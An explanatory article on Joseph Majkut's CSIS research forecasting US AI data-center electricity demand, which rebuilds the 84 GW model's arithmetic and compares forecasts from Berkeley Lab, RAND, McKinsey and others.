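# Joseph Majkut on forecasting AI data-center electricity demand and its uncertainty

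## Joseph Majkut's work on AI and electricity, and how demand is measured

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Data centers store files and run websites, and a growing number train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. Berkeley Lab (2025), a US government research laboratory in California, estimates that the country's data centers used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, or about 4.4 percent of all US electricity that year. Forecasters broadly agree that the share will rise, but they agree much less on how far. The difference matters because utilities have to commit to power plants and transmission lines years before new customers start using electricity.

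Joseph Majkut has spent part of the last two years studying AI data centers' electricity demand. He has led the energy and climate program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, since September 2021 (CSIS, 2021). He came to electricity from climate science, with a Princeton PhD in atmospheric and oceanic sciences and two degrees in mathematics. He spent a year as a science fellow in the US Senate and then ran climate policy at the Niskanen Center, another think tank. His CSIS biography also lists "risk and uncertainty analysis for decisionmaking" among his fields, the part of his background most relevant to forecasting.

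Majkut argues that nobody knows how much electricity data centers will use by 2030, but that they will use much more than they do now, and that policy should start from that premise. How firmly he says this varies with the text and his co-authors.

### The papers, and who paid for them

In March 2025, CSIS published two reports by Majkut, his colleagues Cy McGeady and Barath Harithas, and Karl Smith, an economic policy consultant. *The AI Power Surge*, with Smith as first author, uses a model to test whether investment in generative AI could keep growing through 2030 without running short of money, chips or electricity. In the model, electricity was the tightest constraint, with AI data centers needing as much as 84 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, with McGeady as first author, surveys other people's forecasts, reviews ways to supply the power,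 from delayed coal retirements to new reactors, and proposes federal policies to speed up supply.

OpenAI funded both reports, and both disclose it. At the time, OpenAI was leading Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers, and would gain from any policy that got electricity to them sooner. The funding doesn't make the reports' arithmetic wrong, but it is a reason to look for support elsewhere. Majkut's later papers are of limited help because they reuse the 84 GW projection.

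One of these is CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, which Majkut wrote with Leslie Abrahams, his deputy, in September 2025. CSIS paid for it from general funds, with no direct sponsor. It opens with data-center demand but is mostly about what AI software could do for grid operators. Another is Hitachi Research Institute's *Challenges and Opportunities at the Intersection of AI and Energy*, an undated article by Majkut, McGeady and Avrey Callis, then an intern in the program. It cites the CSIS model, so it probably dates from 2025. The article is meant to show how the US power sector could add capacity quickly now and still grow steadily later.

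The only long text under his name alone is *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal* (Majkut, 2025), a chapter for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, a bipartisan economic policy forum. The chapter treats data centers as one part of a national strategy that also covers gas exports, factories and greenhouse-gas emissions. Majkut also discussed AI's energy use with Gregory Allen, then of the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, in the CSIS podcast episode *The Energy Cost of AI with Joseph Majkut*, which covers the state of the grid, bottlenecks in data-center construction and how US efforts compare with those of other countries.

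In 2026 much of his public work went to other things, among them offshore wind, permitting reform and sanctions on oil exporters. He came back to data centers' wider problem on September 29, in a commentary with Abhinav Subramaniam and Chelsey Gilchrist listed by CSIS. Its subtitle calls long-distance transmission "a Hedge Against Uncertain Large Loads". (Load is the industry's word for the electricity that customers draw from the grid.)

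The texts differ in how certain they sound about growth in demand. The Bottleneck report, by McGeady, Majkut and their CSIS co-authors, uses the strongest wording, calling growth "the definitive long-term direction" of computing demand. Majkut and Abrahams concede "substantial uncertainty" about the amount but call growth toward 10 percent of US electricity within the decade a reasonable estimate. Writing alone, Majkut is more careful still. He reports that forecasters' projections vary a lot but all show dramatic growth, which leaves open the possibility that they are all wrong.

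### Why forecasting went out of practice

US electricity companies used to handle rapid growth well. Between 1982 and 1991 the power sector completed 43 nuclear reactors, and consumption rose every few years by amounts that would alarm planners today. But growth in consumption had been slowing since the 1970s, and the CSIS Bottleneck paper puts the compound annual rate since 2007 at nearly zero. Peak demand, the highest load the grid has to serve at any one moment, was 745 GW nationwide in 2024 and had hardly changed in over a decade.

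When electricity demand is flat, a planner who assumes that next year will look like last year is nearly always right, and regulators and companies come to rely on the same assumption. Majkut writes in the Aspen chapter that "this problem snuck up on us." Over those twenty years, utilities replaced coal plants with gas and renewables without adding to their ability to serve large loads that run day and night.

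Since 2010 the United States has added 172 GW of generating capacity on paper, for a total of 1,318 GW. McGeady, Majkut and their co-authors adjusted that total by counting only the share of each plant type's rated output that PJM, the largest US grid operator, relies on when demand peaks. PJM credits nuclear plants with 95 percent of their rated output, coal with 84, gas with 78, onshore wind with 34 and solar with 13. After that adjustment, the total has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. The researchers describe the calculation as rough, since other grid operators use different discounts. Still, it explains why a forecasting error matters more now than it did in 2005, since there is little spare capacity to meet unexpected demand.

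Whether demand counts as "flat" depends on the starting year. Starting in 2007, just before a deep recession, lowers the average growth rate. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects demand to grow 2 percent a year from 2026 to 2030, twice the pace of 2016 to 2025. That means demand grew by about 1 percent a year in the earlier period. The agency expects data centers to account for about half of the coming growth.

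The US Energy Information Administration also expects electricity demand to grow. In January 2026 it projected growth of 1 percent for that year and 3 percent for 2027, according to OK Energy Today's *EIA—Data Centers fuel strongest 4-year growth in US electricity demand* (2026). Demand would then have risen for four years in a row, for the first time since 2007. These percentages aren't enormous, but they look large to the industry's managers, most of whom have never had to plan for such growth.

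### Speed-to-power

Majkut and his co-authors organise much of their analysis around speed-to-power, which is how long a planned data center has to wait for the electricity it needs. They put the wait in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, at up to seven years, which is longer than chips take to go out of date.

Developers will pay a great deal to shorten the wait for power. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, couldn't get grid power quickly enough for its Memphis site, it rented mobile gas generators, which cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant. In the Aspen chapter, Majkut attributes roughly 80 percent of a data center's total cost to chips, 15 percent to the facility and 5 percent to power. Paying more for electricity therefore raises the total only slightly, while leaving the chips idle wastes most of the money spent.

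Speed-to-power also complicates any forecast, because a data center that can't get connected draws no power. *Bottleneck* names the power sector's ability to keep up as the biggest risk to the high numbers it cites. In the Hitachi Research Institute article, Majkut, McGeady and Callis go further and expect the expansion to run "slower for longer", with politics and construction slowing it. A forecast can therefore be right about how much electricity AI companies will want in 2030 and still overestimate how much they will use.

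### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and the size of the industry

These papers give two different figures for the size of the data-center industry. *The AI Power Surge*, from CSIS, puts the whole sector at roughly 40 GW in 2024, while the Hitachi article puts it at 20 GW. Both figures come from the same data and differ because of the units used.

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which electricity is produced or used, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the total amount over time. A 1 GW load running for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. One large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. A large data center today draws 100 to 200 megawatts, or a tenth to a fifth of that, and AI companies expect single sites to draw 5 GW or more by the end of the decade.

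The estimate of 176 TWh for 2023 comes from Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the Berkeley Lab study on which most of this literature leans. Converting it takes two steps:

- 176 TWh ÷ 8.76 = about 20 GW. This is the sector's average draw over the year.
- 20 GW ÷ 0.5 = about 40 GW. This is the grid connection the sector needs if it uses half of its capacity on average.

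The 0.5 is the utilization rate, the average power a facility draws as a share of the most it could draw. It is below 1 because data center operators request larger connections than they normally use, to allow for backup systems and maintenance. The capacity range that Majkut and his co-authors quote from the study reflects the same rate. Berkeley Lab projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, an average draw of 37 to 66 GW, and the 74 to 132 GW in the CSIS texts is exactly double that.

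The 50 percent utilization figure is uncertain. The laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Sarah Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), describes utilization as poorly documented, puts it at around 50 percent, and adds that the industry is working to raise it. Majkut expects very large AI data centers to draw power close to their full capacity all the time, because their owners want to get the most out of expensive chips. If he is right, 50 percent is too low for the new sites. At 80 percent, the 2028 range would fall to 46 to 83 GW for the same electricity use.

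Electricity consumption can also rise without any increase in grid connections. For 2030, Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh in their central case, which at 50 percent utilization means 148 GW of grid connections. In one alternative scenario, the chips that answer users' requests work harder and draw more power when idle. Consumption rises to 782 TWh, but the equipment is the same, so the connections stay at 148 GW and utilization rises to about 60 percent. The difference would matter to a gas supplier but not to a utility deciding how big a substation to build.

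Part of the confusion comes from the use of different measures. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a slide talk on the first study, pointed out that her laboratory counts electricity consumed, while the data-center industry talks about the capacity of its buildings. She called the conversions between the two "tricky". "Capacity" can mean either the computing load a building is designed for or the larger connection its owner requests from the utility, and neither equals the amount of new generation that the grid has to add.

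Converting capacity to annual energy use is still a useful check on forecasts. In the Bottleneck report, CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis on more than 80 GW of US data centers that could open by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. But 80 GW running at full power all year uses only 701 TWh. The two figures are consistent if the 80 GW covers only the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead, and the computers run near full power almost all the time. That utilization would be far higher than Berkeley Lab assumes.

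S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to US data centers in 2025 at about 64.4 GW, which is almost certainly closer to capacity than to average use. As a year-round average, it would come to 564 TWh, nearly three times the 192 TWh that Smith and colleagues estimate for 2024. The S&P figure includes sites that mine cryptocurrency, which Berkeley Lab leaves out, but cryptocurrency and one more year of growth are unlikely to explain a gap that size.

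Forecasts in different units can look further apart than they are. The table of outside projections in the CSIS (2025) report lists most of them in GW but gives the one from Goldman Sachs in TWh. Goldman Sachs projects that the world's data centers, excluding cryptocurrency, will use 1,040 TWh in 2030, which is an average draw of 119 GW. McKinsey projects 171 to 219 GW for the same year. The two projections are compatible if data centers use 54 to 69 percent of their capacity on average.

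The choice of starting point can also change a conclusion. In the Hitachi Research Institute article, Majkut and his co-authors describe the sector's 20 GW as "capacity", though by the arithmetic above it is an average draw. They then say that even the lowest plausible estimate for 2030, roughly 50 GW, would more than double US data-center demand. That is correct if the starting point is 20 GW, but if the 50 GW is a total for the sector and refers to capacity, it should be compared with 40 GW, which makes the increase 25%.

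## How the CSIS model turns AI investment into electricity demand

The 84 GW figure that recurs in Majkut's papers is based on projected spending. In CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, Karl Smith, Majkut, McGeady and Harithas project how much companies will spend on US data centers for generative AI, calculate how many chips that money will buy, and add up the electricity those chips will draw. The estimate does not depend on how many people use AI or what they do with it. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, which the same four wrote with Navin Girishankar, the head of a CSIS department, calls the demand for computing "nearly inexhaustible" and leaves forecasting it to later research.

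### From dollars to gigawatts

The model counts chips in H100 equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that the authors treat as the current state of the art, and an H100 equivalent is whatever hardware does the same amount of computing in a later year. It gets cheaper each year and draws less power. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the year's capital spending, by extending the trend in Census Bureau data from 2014 to 2024.
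2. Estimate what one megawatt of AI data center costs: the price of as many H100 equivalents as a megawatt can run, plus the building, cooling and installation. The price per H100 equivalent falls 48 percent a year. Its power draw falls from 1,400 watts in 2024 to 249 in 2030, so a megawatt runs about 700 of them in 2024 and about 4,000 in 2030.
3. Divide spending by the cost per megawatt. The result is the capacity added that year, 3 GW in 2024 and 39 GW in 2030.
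4. Subtract old chips. The model retires a fifth of each year's purchases every year, until none are left after five years. What remains is total demand, which rises from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030.

For comparison, the record peak on Texas's main grid is 85 GW.

The authors then consider whether money or chips would run out before electricity. Cumulative spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030, with interest and depreciation of $430 billion a year. They think US capital markets could bear this, though whether AI revenue could is a separate question. The chips would take up 15 to 50 percent of the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips. They didn't check the supply of memory, which has since become scarce. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) cites analysts who think memory production can support at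 most 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. The CSIS model requires 39 GW in the United States alone in 2030.

In the model, a shortage of electricity doesn't slow spending, so the 84 GW is the load the investment would require, whether or not the grid could supply it.

### Checking the arithmetic

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The authors expect H100 equivalents to climb from 2.9 million in 2024 to 159 million in 2030. At 249 watts each, 159 million would draw 39.6 GW, which is the capacity added in 2030, so the figure must be one year's purchases, even though the authors call it a total. At 1,400 watts each, 2.9 million would draw 4.1 GW. That matches total demand in 2024 better than the 3 GW added that year, which would equal only 2.1 million H100 equivalents. The authors may have compared the total installed in 2024 with purchases in 2030 alone.

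The power figure is also slightly off. The authors cite Northeastern University researchers for an improvement of 28 percent a year, which would bring 1,400 watts down to 195 by 2030. Their figure of 249 watts for that year implies an annual improvement of 25 percent.

The price figure matters more. It comes from Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who estimate that AI performance per dollar triples roughly every two years. That rate implies that cost falls 42 percent a year, but the model uses 48 percent. After six years, an H100 equivalent costs a fiftieth of its 2024 price in the model, compared with a twenty-seventh at the 42 percent rate.

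The model can be roughly rebuilt from its published figures, and the rebuild shows how much the price trend matters. In the Aspen chapter, Majkut puts US investment in AI data centers at about $125 billion in 2024. If investment grows 31 percent a year, the cumulative total reaches $2.35 trillion in 2030. The published sentence on the cost split is garbled. Read literally, it means that chips cost more than the facility that includes them, but it makes sense if chips cost two to three times as much as everything else. With chips at 70 percent of the 2024 cost, the rebuild adds 40 GW in 2030 and reaches a total of 80 GW, close to the published 39 GW and 84 GW.

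The price trend has a bigger problem than the missing six points. Fist and Datta's estimate combines better chips with better algorithms. A better algorithm gets more work out of the same chip, so it reduces the cost and the electricity use of a given amount of computing in the same proportion. The model includes only the saving in money, because its wattage trend covers only the chips. As a result, the cost of filling a megawatt with chips falls by almost 90 percent in six years in the model.

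The authors also cite an estimate for hardware alone, from the research group Epoch AI, in which the cost of computing halves every two and a half years, or 24 percent a year. They pass over it because it excludes algorithms, but it is the better match for their wattage trend. Here is the rebuild with each of the three rates and the same spending:

| Yearly fall in chip price | Cost per GW in 2030 | Added in 2030 | Total in 2030 |
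|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (CSIS model) | $16 billion | 40 GW | 80 GW |
| 42% (tripling every two years) | $19 billion | 34 GW | 68 GW |
| 24% (hardware alone) | $44 billion | 14 GW | 32 GW |

Costs so far look more like the bottom row. Majkut's $125 billion for 3 GW comes to about $42 billion per gigawatt in 2024. Under the model's assumptions, that should have fallen to about $27 billion by 2026, but the IEA now puts the most advanced AI data centers at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Average sites may be cheaper, but there is no sign of a steep fall. Berkeley Lab's Smith and colleagues describe a market moving toward fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips, with revenue forecasts rising while forecasts of units shipped drop by as much as half. The model's price trend is also hard to reconcile with Majkut's argument about speed-to-power, which relies on chips making up roughly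 80 percent of a data center's cost. In the rebuild, they make up about a fifth by 2030.

This doesn't show that 84 GW is too high, because other assumptions bias the estimate downward. Spending has grown much faster than the authors expected. The rebuild puts investment in US AI data centers at $214 billion in 2026, while the IEA counts $715 billion in capital spending announced for that year by the largest cloud companies and newer firms that rent out AI computing. The IEA figure is worldwide and covers more than AI, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, at the IEA's cost per gigawatt, $715 billion would pay for 14 to 18 GW, while the rebuild adds only 8 GW in the United States that year.

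The model probably also retires chips too early. It removes a fifth of each batch every year, which gives an average working life of about three years, while Smith and colleagues assume five. Five-year lives would raise the rebuild's total from 80 to 107 GW, or from 32 to 46 GW with the price trend for hardware alone. If demand does reach 84 GW in 2030, it will probably be because companies spent far more than the model assumed, both in total and per gigawatt.

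### Three scenarios and the 50 to 84 GW range

CSIS ran the model for three possible lengths of AI investment boom, each named after an earlier boom. In the longest, the Second Industrial Revolution, AI investment keeps growing at its recent pace for eight years or more. The name refers to the period from 1870 to 1914, when electricity, cheap steel and the combustion engine changed how things are made. In the PC Explosion, the rapid growth that began in 2023 lasts five years, and AI overhauls industries such as software and media but changes the rest of the economy only modestly. In the Dot-Com Boom, the growth lasts two years, so in this scenario it was already ending when the paper came out.

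CSIS thought a two-year boom in AI investment went against most conventional wisdom and kept that scenario as a robustness check. The boom did not end after two years. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, capital spending by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to rise another 75 percent in 2026.

The 84 GW figure comes from the scenario with the longest boom. In the abstract, the authors attribute it to "the most aggressive scenario," but in the body of the paper they call the spending behind it their baseline, and in the conclusion they write that "our model projects" 84 GW. In the *Bottleneck* report, CSIS doesn't mention that the figure comes from the most aggressive scenario and lists it without a range, in a table that gives Berkeley Lab's forecast as 74 to 132 GW. A reader of the table would assume that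 the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower, but 84 GW is the highest of the authors' scenarios. The article for the Hitachi Research Institute gives a lowest plausible estimate for data centers, roughly 50 GW, but it also doesn't mention that 84 GW comes from the highest scenario.

Majkut is clearer in the Aspen chapter, which he wrote alone. He gives 84 GW "in the highest case or 50 GW in the lowest case," but doesn't name the scenario behind the 50. The lowest case should be the Dot-Com Boom, but the numbers fit poorly. In the rebuild, spending that levels off after 2025 produces only 27 GW in 2030, while spending that levels off after 2028 produces 58 GW. The companion CSIS report also fits the longer boom better. It gives ranges of 40 to 90 GW and 80 million to 160 million chips. At 249 watts each, 80 million chips draw 20 GW, which is closer to the 23 GW the rebuild adds in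 2030 after a five-year boom than to the 10 GW it adds after a two-year one.

The 50 GW figure probably comes from the PC Explosion scenario, or from a version of the Dot-Com Boom scenario in which investment keeps growing after the boom ends. Neither describes a crash, since demand would still grow more than twelvefold in six years, from 4 GW to 50 GW.

The gap between 50 and 84 GW is about the peak demand of New York State, and it reflects only uncertainty about how long the boom lasts. Nothing published suggests that chip prices, wattages or lifetimes varied between scenarios. These assumptions matter at least as much. With spending held on its highest path, the price trends and chip lifetimes discussed above give rebuilt totals from 32 to 107 GW.

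### DeepSeek and the rebound argument

In January 2025, weeks before CSIS published its model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones with far less computing. If AI needed less computing, companies might not need to spend $2 trillion on data centers.

Smith, Majkut and their co-authors conclude the opposite. They argue that cheaper AI makes more uses worth paying for, so each gain in efficiency leads to more construction. In *The AI Power Surge*, they expect demand for computing to keep outgrowing projections "no matter how rapidly genAI efficiency improves." Worded this way, the claim is almost impossible to test, because no improvement in efficiency could count against the forecast.

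Their main evidence is OpenAI's Stargate plan, which they describe as the industry's response to cheaper AI. But OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate on January 21, 2025, one day after DeepSeek released R1, so they must have planned it before the release. At most, Stargate shows that R1 didn't deter its backers.

Economists call this a rebound effect. When a service becomes cheaper to run, people use more of it, which reduces the energy saving. Rebounds are common, but the CSIS argument depends on an unusually large one. A rebound of 50 percent still leaves half the saving. Electricity use rises only if the rebound exceeds 100 percent. For example, if the energy per task halves, people have to do more than twice as many tasks.

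In the CSIS model, the power draw of an H100 equivalent falls by a quarter each year, so purchases of computing would have to grow 33 percent a year to keep the load added each year constant. In the highest scenario, purchases roughly double every year.

The authors claim that efficiency itself causes use to grow. A utility needs only the weaker claim that use is growing faster than efficiency for whatever reason, perhaps because the models are getting better. The evidence for that claim is much stronger.

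### Earlier efficiency gains

Past forecasts of runaway electricity demand from computing have a poor record. According to the energy-efficiency advocate Amory Lovins (2025), the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Data centers, which are only one part of information technology, used 4.4 percent in 2023. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who has followed computing's electricity use for decades, co-wrote the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025). The report opens with alarmed recent headlines, including "Amid explosive demand, America is running out of power."

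The French think tank Ifri (2025) estimates that the world's data centers used around 200 TWh a year until 2019, because efficiency gains completely offset a steep rise in computing and storage. Any rebound in those years was therefore at or below 100 percent, and a forecast based on the CSIS argument would have wrongly predicted growth in electricity demand.

Then the gains slowed. Ifri puts consumption at 460 TWh by 2022, but that total includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably exaggerates the jump. The IEA's figures imply only about 415 TWh for 2024.

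Some of the earlier energy savings could not continue indefinitely. Operators sharply cut the electricity data centers use for cooling and other overhead, but overhead can't fall below zero, and according to Ifri, progress on it has stopped. For decades, smaller transistors also delivered more computing without a matching rise in power. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* describes that advantage as weakening just as AI needs large clusters of chips to run continuously.

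DeepSeek's gains came largely from software, and an operator can install a better model on existing chips in an afternoon. But chips cost so much more than power that the operator would naturally give the freed-up chips more work rather than save electricity. An efficiency gain is more likely to reduce consumption by leading companies to order fewer chips in later years.

New hardware takes longer to affect electricity demand. Researchers at EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, expect that a more efficient server would have to be adopted very quickly to affect demand much through 2028, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

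### Energy per task and total use since DeepSeek

The year after R1 was a good test of whether efficiency gains would reduce electricity use. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year, faster than any other efficiency gain in the history of energy. Electricity use still rose 50 percent at AI-focused data centers in 2025, and 17 percent across all data centers.

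If each task took a tenth of the energy and total consumption rose by half, AI data centers performed about fifteen times as many tasks as the year before. Efficiency alone would have cut consumption from 100 to 10, a saving of 90. Consumption rose to 150, so extra use added 140, a rebound of about 156 percent of that saving. This figure is rough because it treats all the growth as a result of efficiency and ignores the electricity used to train new models.

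Much of the extra work probably came from heavier tasks, rather than mainly from more people asking questions. Major AI companies reported about three times as many active users and five times as much revenue, well short of fifteen times. Video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents that carry out long jobs can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The IEA estimates that if AI answered every conventional internet search in the world with a short text, it would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers consume.

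This supports Majkut and his co-authors on the point that matters most to a utility, which is that consumption rose despite a large efficiency gain. It doesn't confirm their highest scenario, in which US demand from AI data centers grows by an average of 66 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. The 50 percent growth in 2025 is lower, though it is a worldwide figure, and the IEA expects growth to slow to about 25 percent a year through 2030.

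It also doesn't show that the rebound will stay above 100 percent. Electricity demand from AI now depends on the small difference between two very fast trends, growth in computing work and gains in efficiency, and neither is easy to predict. If AI data centers had done nine times as much work in 2025 instead of fifteen, with the same gain in efficiency, their electricity use would have fallen by 10 percent.

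## Why forecasts of data-center demand disagree

*Bottleneck* compares CSIS's own 84 GW projection with forecasts from six other groups: Berkeley Lab, the research organisation RAND, the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, the consultancies BCG and McKinsey, and the bank Goldman Sachs. Majkut uses the same comparison in his Aspen chapter. All the forecasts predict growth, but they seem to have little else in common. The table's "growth" column ranges from 196 percent to 2,100 percent.

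That column is misleading. It gives the final figure as a percentage of the starting one, so 196 percent means that demand doesn't quite double. It also takes no account of time, although the forecasts cover anything from three to seven years. Yearly growth rates are easier to compare:

| Forecaster | Coverage | Start | Forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | World, AI only | 11 GW (2024) | 327 GW (2030) | 76% |
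| CSIS | US, AI only | 4 GW (2024) | 84 GW (2030) | 66% |
| Berkeley Lab | US, all data centers | 20 GW (2023) | 74–132 GW (2028) | 30–46% |
| SemiAnalysis | World, all data centers | 49 GW (2023) | 96 GW (2026) | 25% |
| McKinsey | World, all data centers | 55 GW (2023) | 171–219 GW (2030) | 18–22% |
| BCG | World, all data centers | 60 GW (2023) | 127 GW (2028) | 16% |
| Goldman Sachs | World, without cryptocurrency | 400 TWh (2023) | 1,040 TWh (2030) | 15% |

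The two forecasts for AI alone show much faster growth than the rest, mainly because AI data centers started from so little demand. The growth rate in the Berkeley Lab row is too high because it compares an average draw of 20 GW with capacity figures for 2028. With a starting capacity of 40 GW, the laboratory's range is 13 to 27 percent a year, similar to the worldwide forecasts.

Most of the spread therefore comes from what each group counted, but some of it reflects real disagreement. RAND's 327 GW for AI data centers is well above McKinsey's highest figure for all data centers in the same year, and a difference in units can't explain that gap.

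McGeady, Majkut and their co-authors give five reasons for the uncertainty: chip hardware, progress in algorithms, companies' commercial strategies, how widely the economy adopts AI, and how much electricity the power sector can supply. Commercial strategy matters partly because some kinds of AI work use more of a chip's capacity than others. Berkeley Lab's Smith and colleagues assume that servers training new models run at 80 percent of their computing capacity, while those answering users' requests will reach only 20 percent by 2030, because operators need enough capacity for the busiest hours. A given stock of chips would use less electricity if companies shifted it from training to answering requests.

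Assumptions about chip sales affect forecasts even when forecasters use similar methods. In early 2025 the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues now project 649 TWh for that year, and they say the forecast is sensitive to how many servers and AI chips companies will buy.

The CSIS report's figures for capacity and electricity use also don't match. It pairs 80 GW of data centers with 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running nonstop would use only about 700 TWh. The report's regional table suggests why. It shows US capacity growing by 92 GW, from 32 GW in 2024 to 124 GW in 2030, and 92 GW running nonstop would use 806 TWh a year. The CSIS authors probably multiplied the growth in capacity by the number of hours in a year. They then equate the 800 TWh with growth of 3 percent a year in total US electricity demand. At 50 percent utilization, that growth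 would be about 1.6 percent a year.

Forecasters disagree even about how much data-center capacity the US already has. Estimates for 2024 include about 25 GW from the power-equipment company Bloom Energy, 32 GW from SemiAnalysis and 42 GW from the IEA, according to Utility Dive. One reason is that there are no comprehensive statistics on data centers' electricity use, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, written for the US Congress by Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026).

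### Utilities and duplicate requests

Utilities learn about future data centers mostly from developers' requests for power. A developer can send requests to several utilities for a project it will build only once. McGeady warned about these duplicate requests in his CSIS paper *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth*.

The fullest collection of evidence is London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). The consultancy wrote it for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, but much of the testimony comes from people in the industry. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many connection requests as data centers under construction. Meta's former head of energy strategy said technology companies received bids for the same project several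 times. A manager at PJM told a conference that companies were pitching the same data centers in different places.

Duplicate requests cost developers little, because a developer usually signs a binding contract only after the utility has worked out the cost and date of a connection. Utilities increasingly discount early requests, but they have few completed projects on which to base the discount. They also have little reason to be sceptical of requests, since regulators let them earn a return on what they build.

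*Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators, with some updates. In 2022 those forecasts implied that peak demand would grow by 24 GW over five years. By 2025 they implied growth of 166 GW, about 90 GW of it from data centers.

Researchers at the consultancy Grid Strategies think the 90 GW figure is about 25 GW too high. One market tracker counted about 60 GW of data centers due to open before 2029, and an investment bank used chip shipments to estimate 65 GW by 2030. Both figures could be too low, because the tracker may miss projects and the bank made its estimate in mid-2024, before much of the recent increase in spending.

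Wilson and colleagues found another sign that the utilities' forecasts are exaggerated. The forecast growth in energy use is consistent with the forecast growth in peak demand only if new load averages 96 percent of its peak. Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia, reported 82 percent for its large data centers in 2024. Growth in other customers' off-peak use explains part of the difference, but some utilities seem to assume that data centers always run at full power.

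Recent utility forecasts have also been too low. In 2022 they implied 18 GW of growth in peak demand by 2025, and by 2025 the estimate had risen to 25 GW. In 2022, Georgia Power forecast a summer peak of 16.2 GW in 2030. Three years later it forecast 25.8 GW for 2030, and its starting point for 2025 was already above the old forecast for 2030. Duplicate requests are a good reason to discount a utility's list of projects, but the total won't necessarily be too high, because new projects keep arriving.

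### Counting chips, equipment and projects

A forecaster who counts chips avoids double-counting duplicate requests, since a company can install each chip in only one place. London Economics used chip supply to test the utilities' forecasts. It added up data-center projections covering 77 percent of the US power sector, using the low end of any range, and found growth of 57 GW from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated that all the additional AI chips made worldwide in those years could draw only 63 GW. For the forecasts to be right, the United States would need more than 90 percent of those chips, although it accounts for slightly less than half of world chip demand.

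The test depends on how fast chip production grows. London Economics assumed 10.7 percent a year, which it considered generous because growth over the previous decade had been 6.1 percent. That assumption now looks far too low for AI chips. In the market forecast that Smith and colleagues use, shipments rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, or 18 percent a year, and newer chips also draw more power.

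*Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), from the research firm BloombergNEF, estimates that AI chip sales could support 325 GW of new data centers worldwide between 2023 and 2033. That is about 30 GW a year, compared with roughly 10 GW in the London Economics test. Even with the memory shortage described by the IEA, 25 GW a year would be possible. The claim that the world can't make enough chips for the utilities' forecasts is therefore probably wrong, though the evidence of duplicate requests still holds.

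Berkeley Lab also counts equipment, multiplying the number of servers in use by the power each draws, then adding storage, networking and cooling. The method works well for the recent past but less well for 2030, because chip orders run only six months to two years ahead. It may also overstate US demand. The sales data don't show where companies install the custom chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves, so Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States in their central case, although Google rents out some of its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

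The laboratory's forecasts have held up fairly well so far. Its revised estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the range it published in December 2024, and its new central figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is near the middle of the old range of 325 to 580 TWh.

Other analysts count announced projects, which are easy to find but often late. BloombergNEF examined the 100 largest data centers planned in the United States and found that 52 of them, with a combined capacity of 87 GW, came from companies that had never built one. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate from May 2026 that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two will open on time.

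AI companies' own plans are no more dependable for a single site. Microsoft put three Ohio data centers on hold in 2025 and said it was slowing or pausing some early projects. But total investment kept growing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could together spend $700 billion in 2026, according to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*. A local utility can therefore lose its largest expected customer in the same year that the national forecast rises.

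### When the grid sets the limit

McGeady, Majkut and their co-authors think electricity will hold back data centers more than chips or money will. They argue that the country has almost no spare generating capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. Gas-turbine manufacturers are sold out for years, and the authors thought a gas plant ordered in early 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. Large new reactors would take until the early 2030s at the earliest.

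Their figures can be used to roughly check the 84 GW. They cite 30 to 70 GW of gas plants that could open by 2030. If solar and wind also kept growing at their 2024 pace, the total new supply would be 57 to 88 GW after the discounts PJM applies for availability at peak demand. This total excludes batteries, which would increase it, and coal retirements, which would reduce it. AI data centers alone could therefore need nearly all of the new supply, and utilities expect another 76 GW of peak growth from everyone else.

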